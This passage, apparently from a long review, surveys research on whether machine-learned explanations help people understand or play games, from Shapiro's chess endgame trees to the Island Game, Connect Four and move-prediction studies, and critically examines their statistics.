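The structure also reduced the number of examples ID3 needed, from 175 for a single large tree to 61. To estimate how much the structure contributed, Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without it and built 66 trees. Deciding whether a random position is won takes 0.959 bits of information, the entropy of the whole set of positions, and the unstructured trees supplied an average of 0.151 bits. He concluded that the expert's structure accounted for about 84% of the solution's power. He added that ID3 may simply work better with fewer attributes at a time, which would make 84% an overestimate.

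Shapiro rated how well people could understand each kind of tree: unstructured trees built from a table were poor, structured trees built from a table were good, and structured trees built from an expert's examples were excellent. The ratings are his own judgement, and the last two kinds of tree come from different endings, so they differ in more than the source of their examples. But he gives a plausible reason for the difference. In the simpler ending, king and pawn against king, he could check his work against a table and often altered an attribute just to correct a single error. The trees stayed short, but their attributes became cumbersome and obscure. In the harder ending he had no table at first, and every attribute had to make sense to the expert who would criticise it.

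A readable tree can also classify a position correctly for the wrong reason. In two of Shapiro's examples, White had already been checkmated. The tree had a separate test for checkmate, but it classified both positions as not won because of tests for other features. Anyone relying on the printed explanation would have learned an odd reason why White had not won, and checking only the classifications could not have revealed this.

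All this took a lot of work. Shapiro's team built a first version without consulting specialists, and it was wrong in about 1% of positions, or roughly 2,000. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then helped as the expert through further rounds of examples and corrections. Some of the examples from experts were wrong, which Shapiro describes as a major annoyance, and somebody had to define and program each attribute. Near the end 15 errors remained, and Shapiro corrected them all in under two hours with the help of the program's printed reasons for each verdict. He also turned these printed reasons into a tutorial manual. He says he knew nothing about the ending at the start and could later discuss it with Kopec as an equal. This is encouraging, but he had spent far longer on the rules than any reader of the manual would.

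Gaines disagrees about how much the structure mattered. He considers the nine trees fairly difficult to understand individually and incomprehensible when combined. His program, Induct, produces general rules with exceptions. It built a correct solution from the 3,196 lists without being told about any sub-problems, and that solution was about as simple as the structured one. He concludes that most of the expert's knowledge was in the attributes. If he is right, an expert could skip dividing up the problem but would still have to find 36 good questions to ask about a position. Gaines judged what people can understand by the size and appearance of the rules, and like Shapiro he did not test any readers.

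Michie's group also tried to automate the invention of concepts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a program called CIGOL that received two chess positions, both illegal because the kings stood on neighbouring squares. Its first rule was far too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between ranks 4 and 5 and between ranks 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user called it "adjacent". The program had found a useful grouping, but a person had to recognise what it meant. When CIGOL accepted all its own proposals automatically, it usually ended up with some false rules.

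### Can experts master what the table contains?

A rule that experts find readable may not help them play better. Michie later made this kind of improvement in human performance part of his definition of "ultra-strong" machine learning. His group also looked at whether an expert could learn directly from a table, decades before grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas.

The researchers chose the ending of two bishops against a knight. Endgame books had taught that the knight's side could hold out with a particular defensive set-up, but another of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops always win. John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar, studied the ending, and the researchers later tested him. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he mastered at least part of it, but not all. This is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion of a printed tree, because the researchers could check his play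 against the table. But Roycroft was one exceptional person with an unusual interest in endgames. Without comparing him to a similar expert who had studied only books, we cannot tell how much of his progress came from the table.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder to understand. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves in which both sides played perfectly, and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie suggest that the complexity of the problem overawed the grandmasters, but some may have been too busy to analyse 71 moves.

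Jansen later ran experiments in which people played the queen's side against different programs. One program defended by following the table. Others also used what he had learned about human habits to steer the game towards positions that people find difficult, sometimes choosing moves that were not the best according to the table. People who faced these programs made larger errors on average than those who faced the first. The number of moves to a forced win is therefore an imperfect measure of how hard a position is for a person.

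## Do machine explanations make people play better?

Shapiro and Gaines mostly judged whether a learned rule was understandable themselves. In 1988 Michie proposed a stricter standard: a machine has taught people something only if they perform better afterwards. Later experiments with a disguised version of noughts and crosses applied this standard directly, and a Connect Four experiment measured nearly the same thing.

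### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner performs better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. MENACE was a weak learner because its knowledge consisted of bead counts. ID3 was a strong learner because a decision tree is an explicit rule. However, the tree that baffled chess experts would presumably have failed the ultra-strong test.

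The last criterion leads to a simple measure, the explanatory effect:

E = C_ex − C

Here C_ex is the average accuracy on new questions for people who briefly studied a machine explanation, and C is the average for people who studied only examples. If the two groups score 70% and 60%, the effect is +10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation did harm. This comparison is demanding because the explanation has to help people more than studying examples does, not just more than no study at all.

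In a game, E measures how much people learn about good play, and not how well they know the particular player.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning to Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, whose 2018 experiment did not use a game. Students tried to work out a relation between made-up chemical substances from a few examples, and only one of 22 found the right rule. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test. After reading the rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Some of this gain could have come from practice, but a separate group that read the rules straight away averaged 4.33. The task suited machine explanation because the relation was very hard to discover but fairly easy to apply once stated.

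### Rules for winning in one, two and three moves

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) applied the measure to noughts and crosses in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Their program, MIPlain, learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

MIPlain is a variant of an earlier program, MIGO, which learned by playing against a perfect opponent and started with only two concepts, a legal move and a won board. MIGO's rule for winning in two moves amounts to a search. It looks for a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that prevents a win on the next turn. The researchers gave MIPlain one more concept, the "pair", which means two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. With this concept, it learned rules that people can apply by looking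 at the board:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can use the rule for winning in two.

The counts include only the player's own moves. Suppose X has the top left corner and O has the middle of the top edge. X can win in three moves, starting with the bottom left corner. This makes a pair in the left column, which O has to block. X then takes the centre and has a pair on each diagonal. O has no pair to complete and can block only one of X's, so X wins on its third move.

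The condition on the opponent's pairs matters. In the same starting position, X could also make one pair by taking the bottom right corner. O would then block in the centre, which would give O a pair in the middle column. X would have to respond to that threat and could no longer force a win. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" can therefore choose the wrong move.

The rules are short largely because they use the concept of a pair, which people supplied, just as chess experts supplied the attributes for Shapiro's endgame trees.

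### A disguised game

The researchers first tested the explanations with ordinary noughts and crosses. They ran three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and a mixed group recruited online, and found no consistent effect in any. They suggest that the adults already played too well to improve much, while the pupils had limited attention and received too much information. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

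They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by taking all the territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The two games are isomorphic, meaning every position and move in one corresponds to one in the other. If the islands stand for the three rows, the five resources stand for the three columns and two diagonals, and the territory that corresponds to the centre has three resources. Players can no longer see the lines, so their experience of noughts and crosses helps much less.

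Everyone learned the rules and the concept of a pair, played a practice game against a random opponent and took a test of 15 questions. In each question, participants saw a position and had to choose the best move. There were five questions for each length of win. Participants then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves and finding out which was right. The group given explanations also saw pictures and sentences based on MIPlain's rules. For a win in two, these explained that the right move gave the player two pairs and left the opponent with none, and that the wrong move did not create enough pairs. The final test used rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

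This is a fair test of the explanations because the control group also knew about pairs and saw the correct answers. Any difference should come from the explanations of how to use pairs. However, the final questions were not very new, because rotating a position in the Island Game changes how it looks but not its structure.

The main comparison involved 58 of the 90 people recruited online, 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly at winning in one move. At winning in two, they started at a similar level, but the group with explanations did better in the final test after training (p = 0.028).

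Ai and colleagues report that the explained group's performance on winning in three fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). They give this figure for the change between that group's first and last tests. They call the explanations harmful, but they define harm as a difference between the groups. Both groups had the same initial performance on these questions, so a fall in only one group would support the claim. If the control group also got worse, perhaps because people were tired near the end of a session of up to an hour, the explanations might have had little or no effect. The direct test would compare the two groups' final scores or their changes.

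The evidence for the benefit is also weaker than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tested three lengths of win, each at a 5% threshold. A standard Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 1.7%, which the two-move result does not meet.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it satisfies two limits, one on learning the rule and one on applying it. The idea resembles Michie's human window, which Ai also mentions in slides on the study.

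The limit on learning treats a person as somebody who searches through possible rules until they find one that fits. The number of possible sets of rules is

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses, or individual lines, in the set. Every clause follows one of m templates. Each template has one slot for the condition being defined and up to j slots for the conditions that define it, and each slot can contain any of p concepts. A single clause can therefore take m × p^(1 + j) forms, and n clauses multiply this number by itself n times.

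For the Island Game, the researchers use four templates, two concepts (a move and the number of pairs) and at most two defining conditions. Each clause can therefore take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms, and four clauses can be combined in 32⁴ = 1,048,576 ways. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses once it includes the rule for winning in two, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion, combinations. If people can handle no more than four clauses, the three-move rule is far too complex for them, and the theory predicts that explaining it will do harm because they will learn only part of it.

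The limit on application concerns the mental effort of using a rule, measured by adding up points for each item a person has to keep track of. A variable counts as 1 point and a noughts and crosses board as 10 (1 for the board itself and 1 for each square). Finding one legal move adds up to 34 points: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer (which includes the boards before and after the move), and 1 for recognising that there is an answer.

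An explanation should help only if using its rule takes less work than solving the problem with the fewest possible concepts, as MIGO does. MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule for winning in one move, so explaining it should bring no benefit. For longer wins, counting pairs takes less work than searching. Of the three rules, only the one for winning in two moves is both short enough to learn and easy enough to be worth using.

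The theory fits the results well, but partly because the researchers used the same experiment to set one of its limits. After the final test, 30 online participants and 13 students wrote down the strategy behind six of their moves. The researchers counted how many of the rule's conditions about pairs each answer mentioned, and inferred that the online participants could manage two clauses and the students four. In a poster on the study, Ai and colleagues use the four-clause limit to explain the harm in the online group, although they inferred a limit of two for that group.

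With everything else fixed, B depends only on n, so comparing a million combinations with 34 billion gives no more information than comparing four clauses with seven. The two-move rule, with two clauses, seemed to help, while the three-move rule, with seven, seemed to do harm. Any limit from two to six clauses would fit these results. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the limit in one group and use it to predict another group's results, preferably with rules of three, four, five and six clauses.

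The number of clauses people write down may also be a poor measure of how many they understand. Nobody gave a high-quality description of the three-move strategy, but many still chose the right move. Among the three-move answers that the researchers asked online participants to explain, 15 of 29 were correct in the control group and 14 of 29 in the explained group. This is no sign of harm, but the evidence is weak because the researchers chose which moves to ask about partly according to whether people had got them wrong or hesitated.

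### How much the Island Game shows

The researchers chose the 58 participants because their first scores were within one standard deviation of the average. This was meant to leave out people who had little room to improve and people who were struggling with the interface. The selection used only scores from before the training, so it should not favour either group. But the results apply to people who start at a middling level, and we do not know how the explanations affected the weakest and strongest participants.

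There were too few students to settle the question. After a similar selection, seven had explanations and two did not, an imbalance the researchers attribute to people leaving during the experiment. When asked to describe two-move wins in writing, students who had explanations gave 9 high-quality answers out of 23, compared with 1 out of 9 for the others. Among online participants, the figures were 2 out of 37 and 1 out of 33. Ai and colleagues count these results as support for the hypothesis that explanations improve descriptions of two-move wins, but the online groups differed by only one high-quality answer, and the student control group had four people.

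They also count the lack of a significant benefit for one-move wins as confirmation that a rule which saves no effort brings no benefit. The theory does predict a null result, but a small study often produces one even when there is a real effect. With 29 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

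The Island Game study suggests that a correct and readable explanation can sometimes make people play worse. This is plausible because people given the three-move explanation have to follow their own move, the opponent's reply and a second move before they see why the first one works. In one example, a participant passed up an immediate win. People may remember part of a strategy and use it where it doesn't apply.

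Ai and colleagues suggested teaching complicated strategies in smaller steps. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) tested this idea with sorting instead of a game. Some people learned to merge two sorted lists before they learned to sort, and others learned in the opposite order. In each order, some people received explanations of merging and others did not. Ai's related doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, reports that building on simpler concepts improved performance and that novices rediscovered efficient algorithms. This supports teaching in steps, but nobody has yet shown that it would remove the harm in the Island Game.

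### Reasons for moves in Connect Four

The experiment in *State2Explanation* also used short reasons, but its participants played whole games. The researchers recruited novices online and kept 75 who finished the Connect Four study. Participants played three scored games before watching an expert and three after, all against a well-trained program. The expert was also a trained program, but the researchers did not tell participants this in case it affected their attitude.

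The five groups of 15 differed in what they saw while watching. One saw only the moves. Another saw a sentence naming each move, and a third also saw the move's estimated value compared with the alternatives. The other two saw reasons for moves. For example, a move in column 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Rules written by experts supplied the correct reasons for one of these groups, and a trained model chose the reasons for the other. The reasons used five concepts: winning, blocking a win, taking the centre, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. Moves that matched none of these concepts got a neutral sentence.

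The researchers ran a similar study with 105 people and Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The reasons here concerned things like position, speed, tilt and fuel. The table gives the average change in score from the first set of games to the second. The two games use different scoring systems, so these changes can only be compared within a column.

| Information shown | Connect Four | Lunar Lander |
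|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its value | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Reasons assigned by expert rules | 0.256 | – |
| Reasons chosen by the model | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Model's reasons, filtered | – | 0.034 |
| Model's reasons, grouped | – | 0.100 |
| Model's reasons, filtered and grouped | – | 0.156 |

In Connect Four, the group that saw the model's reasons improved significantly more than the groups that saw no information, only the action, or the action and its value. It improved more than the group with no information by over one standard deviation, a large difference. Values alone did not help, even though they are more precise than the reasons. A novice who learns that column 4 has a higher value than column 3 still has to work out why, which may take a search far beyond their ability.

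The same kind of reason did not improve people's play in Lunar Lander. The program acts many times a second, and almost every action brought another long sentence about position, speed, tilt and fuel. The researchers shortened the explanations by filtering and grouping them. Filtering kept only the reasons that mattered at that moment, using thresholds that an expert chose by studying the program's behaviour. Grouping combined a repeated pattern into one sentence, such as telling people to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. Only the two methods together produced a significant improvement over seeing no information. This result, from a different task and team than the Island Game, fits the idea that too much information can cancel the benefit of an explanation.

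The result is harder to interpret because the researchers scored Connect Four players on their individual moves rather than on the share of games they won. Players got 10 points for a winning move, 5 for blocking a win, 1 for taking the centre and 1 for making an unblocked three in a row, and the total was divided by the number of moves. The explanations mentioned these same concepts, so people could raise their score by following them even if they did not win more often. The advantage over the group with no information was 0.254 points per move, or about 3 points for somebody who makes 12 moves in a game. That is the same as three extra moves in the centre, or less than one extra block. Better blocking would surely help a novice, but we cannot tell from the score whether people learned when to ignore the centre.

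Participants in all the groups tended to agree that their play had improved, including those whose scores had not changed, so their own impressions could not be used to tell who had improved.

### The same concepts as a training signal

The *State2Explanation* team also used the concepts to train the learned player. They built a model that represents both board positions and sentences as lists of numbers, called embeddings. For each move, it takes the boards before and after, and training brings their embedding close to that of the matching sentence. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

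L = (1/N) × Σ (‖s − e‖ − y)²

where s is the embedding of the boards, e is the embedding of the sentence, and N is the number of examples. The target distance y is 0 if the sentence matches the move and 1 if it doesn't. To explain a new move, the model picks the sentence whose embedding is closest. For Connect Four it chose from nine sentences and picked the right one about 88% of the time.

During the player's training, this choice determined whether a move earned an extra reward. If the model connected a move with blocking a win, the player received 5 points without waiting for the result of the game. This technique is called reward shaping. The player used MuZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepMind, and reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than a version without extra rewards. About 14% of the sentences chosen during training were wrong, but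 this did not noticeably slow learning. In Lunar Lander, the method performed about as well as an existing reward function written by experts.

The same small vocabulary helped both people and a program. But the expert rules could already detect every concept in Connect Four, and rewarding the player directly from those rules worked about as well as using the model. The researchers suggest collecting concepts from commentators or from people thinking aloud in domains where nobody can write such rules, which would be a harder test.

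The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people understood the player. The model receives the boards before and after a move but no information from inside the player's network, so it would give the same reason for that move whoever made it. A player might choose column 4 because of a threat six moves later, while the explanation mentions only the centre.

### Explanations written by language models

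People wrote the sentence templates for both the Island Game and *State2Explanation*. Writing templates for every new task takes a lot of work, so Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate it with language models. In their experiment, people looked for a faulty component in an electrical circuit, a blockage in a system of water pipes, and a number in an ordered list, rather than playing a game.

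In all three tasks, the best strategy is to choose the test that provides the most information. If any of eight components could be faulty, a test that splits them into four and four provides 1 bit, while one that separates a single component from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits. These figures come from the same entropy formula that ID3 uses. Participants scored between 0 and 1 for each choice, depending on how much information their test would provide compared with the best available test.

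A program first learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models specialised in code described the rules in plain English, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then rated explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. They rated explanations from this process higher than those a language model wrote without the code models' descriptions. They also rated its explanations of the Island Game higher than the handwritten templates from the earlier study.

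The researchers then checked the top-rated quarter of the explanations for each task and chose which ones to use. They needed this check because the three judges had given 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation built on a false assumption about circuits. For one of the tasks, other high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit.

The researchers analysed data from 144 of the 150 people recruited for the trial. Forty studied on their own, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short texts written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits with visual feedback, which included extra highlights for the two groups that received explanations. They then answered five questions on each of the three tasks.

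The planned analysis found no significant differences between the groups on any task (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water and 0.41 for lists). The language models' explanations therefore failed the ultra-strong test. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but it provides no evidence that the judges' high ratings predict what people will learn.

The expert texts seemed to help participants who scored higher on the first question. Ai and colleagues divided participants by that score, with 56 in the higher group and 88 in the lower. In the higher group, those given expert texts did better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038), by about one standard deviation in each case. The language models' explanations gave even this group no advantage over studying alone (p = 0.75).

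The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it needs to be repeated. A single question is a rough measure of ability, and dividing 56 people into three groups leaves fewer than 20 in each on average. The researchers found further benefits when they also divided people by reading time, but the benefit appeared among slower readers for lists and faster readers for water, and then only on difficult questions. With enough such divisions, some will look significant by chance.

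Ai and colleagues think the language models' explanations were too complicated for the task. In 38 words, the experts told people to choose the best test by comparing the sizes of the two groups and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version took more than 300 words and introduced four named tools before explaining how to use them. This is consistent with the cognitive window, but the trial did not vary length on its own, so the experts' texts may have worked better for another reason.

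One possible reason is that the language model's text was inaccurate. In the experts' text, the player divides the components with a test by starting at the test point and working back to those that feed only into it. If supplying power there turns the light on, the fault must be among them. The language model's text instead has the player look for components that get their power only from the test point, which are a different set. The researchers judged that this text correctly described the learned strategy, but it appears to reverse the direction of the current. Readers who followed it carefully could have ended up more confused than those who skipped it.

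The language models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may write better explanations, but researchers would still need to test those explanations on people. The judges gave low marks to the Island Game templates, the only explanations of that game with any evidence that they help people play it. Ai and colleagues did not test the higher-rated replacements on players.

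## Can people predict a learned player's next move?

A prediction task measures how well people know a learned player by comparing their predictions with the moves it makes. The Island Game and Connect Four experiments instead measured how well people play.

### Why prediction counts as understanding

Researchers often use prediction to judge a person's mental model of a system. Anderson and colleagues regard it as a demanding test because a good mental model lets someone understand a system's behaviour, while a very good one lets them anticipate it. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, defined "simulatability" as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

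Prediction is also easy to score. An answer is right if it matches the player's move, and with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time on average. A written description of the player can contain more information, but somebody has to grade it, and people may understand more than they can put into words.

### Predicting a player by knowing the game

The main problem is that predicting a strong player's moves mostly tests knowledge of the game. Suppose a player makes the best move in 90 positions out of 100, and each position has only one best move. A spectator who always finds the best move, and assumes the player will too, scores 90%. A second spectator, who can also predict half of the player's errors, scores 95%. Their overall scores are close, but in the 10 positions where the player errs, the first spectator scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

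Positions with several equally good moves are useful for the same reason. Every opening in noughts and crosses leads to a draw under best play, so even someone who knows the game perfectly would need to know the habits of a particular copy of MENACE to predict whether it will start in a corner or in the centre. These positions are useful only if the player has such habits, because even someone with a perfect mental model of a player can't predict its choice if it picks among good moves at random.

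Language models that stand in for human participants have a similar problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can predict what a model will do without using the explanation.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using an artificial task instead of a game. Its 200 participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each one to class A or B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Each line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band, to find the right stretch. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

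Participants averaged 69% accuracy when the band was in exactly the right place, compared with 50% for guessing. When the band covered only 70% of the right stretch, the average fell to 54%. Even with perfect bands, scores ranged from near chance to very high, and only 14 of 51 participants could name the peaks and valleys as the rule afterwards. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong rule. Taking away prior knowledge makes prediction a cleaner test, but a good score doesn't guarantee that someone can explain how the system works.

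### Four Towers

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) first reported the Four Towers experiment, in which 124 people predicted 14 attacks by a tank. The tank gains points when it damages or destroys enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. It must attack something at every decision. Its remaining health carries over to the next map, so attacking a large fort may earn many points but shorten the tank's life.

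One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. Participants saw each explanation only after they had made a prediction and seen the attack, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one.

Reward bars split the score that the player expects into its sources. The player had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added up their outputs:

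Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here, s is the position, a is an attack, and Q_c is the future reward of type c that the player expects after that attack. The sum covers all six types, and the player chooses the attack with the highest total. In an invented example, the player expects one attack to gain 120 points from enemy forts and lose 40 from damage to friends, for a total of 80. It expects another to gain 90 and lose 5, for a total of 85. The player chooses the second attack, and the bars show that it does so because the expected loss from damage to friends is smaller.

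The saliency maps show which objects in the game affect these estimates most. The program changes one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and recalculates Q_c. The more Q_c changes, the brighter the object appears. Participants who saw both explanations had 24 reward bars on the screen, each with five saliency maps.

After the last decision, participants described how the tank made its choices. The researchers graded the descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: the tank acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They made small adjustments for other insights and mistakes. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005), and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. This result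 is fairly strong because it would survive a correction for comparing all six pairs of groups.

However, the grading favoured people who had seen the reward bars. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the tank maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars, which show forecasts of that score. Some of them may have repeated what was on the screen without being able to use it.

The bars did help eight participants notice a flaw in the player that they could not have worked out from the rules. No one who hadn't seen the bars noticed it. The player's estimates included heavy losses from damaging its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates during training, when it made some random moves that could hit friends, but it stopped making random moves once training ended. Knowing about the flaw would hardly improve anyone's predictions, because the tank seemed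 to attack friends only when it had no other option.

The groups' predictions did not differ significantly. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for improvement. At two other decisions, where the tank attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest among similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

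The fourth decision is a better test of whether people understood the player. The player attacked an enemy fort, which 77% of participants failed to predict. Most participants expected it to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friend. None of the six types of reward covers enemy tanks, so the player probably had little to gain from destroying one. About two-thirds of those who predicted correctly had seen reward bars, compared with about half of all participants. The two groups with reward bars also made the most accurate predictions at all three decisions with an enemy tank on the map. This suggests that people learned something about the player's priorities from the bars, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results.

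At three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. Another participant, who had both explanations, tried to consider the tank's own health, the enemies' health and which targets were friendly, and chose the wrong target. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Averaging over all 14 decisions hides these differences in accuracy because gains at some cancel losses at others.

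Participants also explained each prediction. Some said what they would do in the tank's place, such as "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally". Such an answer may be right, but it gives no information about the player.

### Near misses on the 9-4-4 board

Scoring was harder for Koujalgi and colleagues, because a participant on the 9-4-4 board can be wrong in about 30 ways. Their paper gives the number of options as 36 in some places and 144 in others. The 144 comes from multiplying the board's 36 squares by the four in a row needed to win, but the length of a winning row doesn't add any moves.

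When the predictions were scored as right or wrong, almost everybody failed the first three (a floor effect) and almost everybody got the fourth right (a ceiling effect). The count of 80 correct answers on the fourth is uncertain, because a figure caption in the same paper gives 89.5%, or 77 of the 86 people. The second and third predictions had only three correct answers each among eight groups of about 11 people, so a difference between groups could have been statistically significant only if all three correct answers were in one group.

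On the second question, 53 people chose the same wrong square, and on the third, 38 did, so the wrong answers were not random guesses. The popular wrong choice on the second question was one of the four squares that Sky, the player they were watching, rated highest. Sky's moves on these two questions made three in a row. People seem to have found a good move without knowing which of several good moves Sky would choose, and the displays of its scores did not help them work that out. On the fourth question, Sky could win at once, so participants needed only the rules to predict its move.

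Sky may also have been hard for anyone to predict. It was one of a dozen copies of a trained network that the researchers had altered with random noise. Some participants concluded it was behaving randomly and seemed to stop trying to understand it.

### Partial credit

To distinguish a near miss from a bad guess, Koujalgi and colleagues propose measures based on the player's own scores for the available moves. The first is loss in value,

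LV = V(â) − V(a)

where â is the move the player made, a is the move the participant predicted, and V is the value the player gives a move (in 9-4-4, wins minus losses). The second measure, loss in rank, is the number of places by which the predicted move falls below the player's choice in its list of moves from best to worst. A correct prediction has a loss of 0 on both measures.

Two mistakes with the same loss in rank can have different losses in value. At the first prediction, Sky valued its best move at 0.2118 and its second-best at 0.2009, so anyone who predicted the second-best move had a loss in value of 0.0109, or about 1 percentage point. At the second prediction, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same kind of mistake led to a loss in value of 0.0427, about four times as much. The loss in rank was 1 in both cases. Loss in value shows that Sky's first decision was much closer,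 but loss in rank is easier to use when the values have no obvious meaning.

The third measure compares the player's ranking with the predictions of a whole group. The researchers rank the squares by how many people chose them and leave out those that nobody chose. They then calculate a modified form of rank-biased overlap, an existing measure of how similar two ranked lists are:

mRBO = A(k) × pᵏ + ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A(d) × pᵈ

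The sum runs from d = 1 to k, the length of the longer list. A(d) is the number of squares that appear in the top d places of both lists, divided by the smaller of d and the shorter list's length. The constant p is between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to agreement further down the lists. The score is 0 if the lists have no squares in common and 1 if they match in order to the end of the shorter list.

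Suppose most of a group predict the player's best move and the rest predict its third-best. The group's ranking of moves then agrees with the player's completely at depth 1, by half at depth 2, and completely from depth 3 onwards. If p is 0.9, depth 2 has a weight of 0.09, so the disagreement lowers the score by 0.045, to 0.955. The group without explanations got this score on the fourth prediction. Under the original measure, that group scored 0.65 and a group in which everybody was right scored 0.57, so the researchers changed the formula. The new version gives the group in which everybody was right a score of 1. It still produces only one number per group, which leaves no variation between individuals to test, and it doesn't reflect the size of the majority.

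Partial credit also makes it harder to separate knowledge of Sky from knowledge of the game. Sky's high-valued moves are mostly sensible, so a participant who picks a sensible move gets a good score without knowing anything about Sky. When the researchers converted ranks into school grades, with an A for any of the top four moves, scores on the second and third predictions went from clustering near the minimum to clustering near the maximum. Most people now appeared to do well on questions where they had failed to predict Sky's move.

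Koujalgi and colleagues also applied their measures to Four Towers. At the first decision, the player valued the four attacks at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points, so the second-best answer was far better than the third. Even when the scoring gave credit for such differences, the groups' predictions did not differ significantly in rank (p = 0.59) or value (p = 0.87).

### One significant result

The new measures produced one significant difference in the 9-4-4 study, which suggests that explanations did harm. The table gives each group's average loss in rank, where lower is better. It labels the three displays of Sky's scores "timeline", "board charts" and "sorted".

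| Displays | First prediction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Timeline | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Board charts | 7.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Sorted | 7.1 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Timeline and board charts | 9.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Timeline and sorted | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Board charts and sorted | 15.4 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| All three | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

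On the first prediction, the groups differed significantly in loss in rank (p = 0.042). The difference came from the people who saw both the board charts and the sorted display. When the researchers left them out, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.68).

This is weak evidence that the combination confuses people. The researchers tested four predictions and also looked at other measures. Even with only one test per prediction, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% if the tests were independent. The result doesn't meet the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 1.25%. Leaving out the most extreme of eight groups will usually make a difference disappear, so that step adds little.

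The other results also don't fit the idea that combining the two displays does harm. People who saw only one display, and people who saw both plus the timeline, did better than those who saw nothing. The supposedly confused group also got the fourth prediction entirely right. It had only 13 members, so a few bad guesses could have raised its average error considerably.

Koujalgi and colleagues present the result as a difference that right-or-wrong scoring would have missed. They also acknowledge that a significant result doesn't show whether a measure is valid. A better check would test the measures on people whose knowledge of a player is already known to differ, for example because some have watched it for much longer.

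### Predictions in newer studies

In some newer studies, people predict a move while looking at an explanation that contains the answer. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, had 50 people work out moves in the maze game Ms. Pacman from a decision tree that imitates a learned player. Each person did this four times. The tree's features are unnamed numbers from a neural network. In one example, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7.

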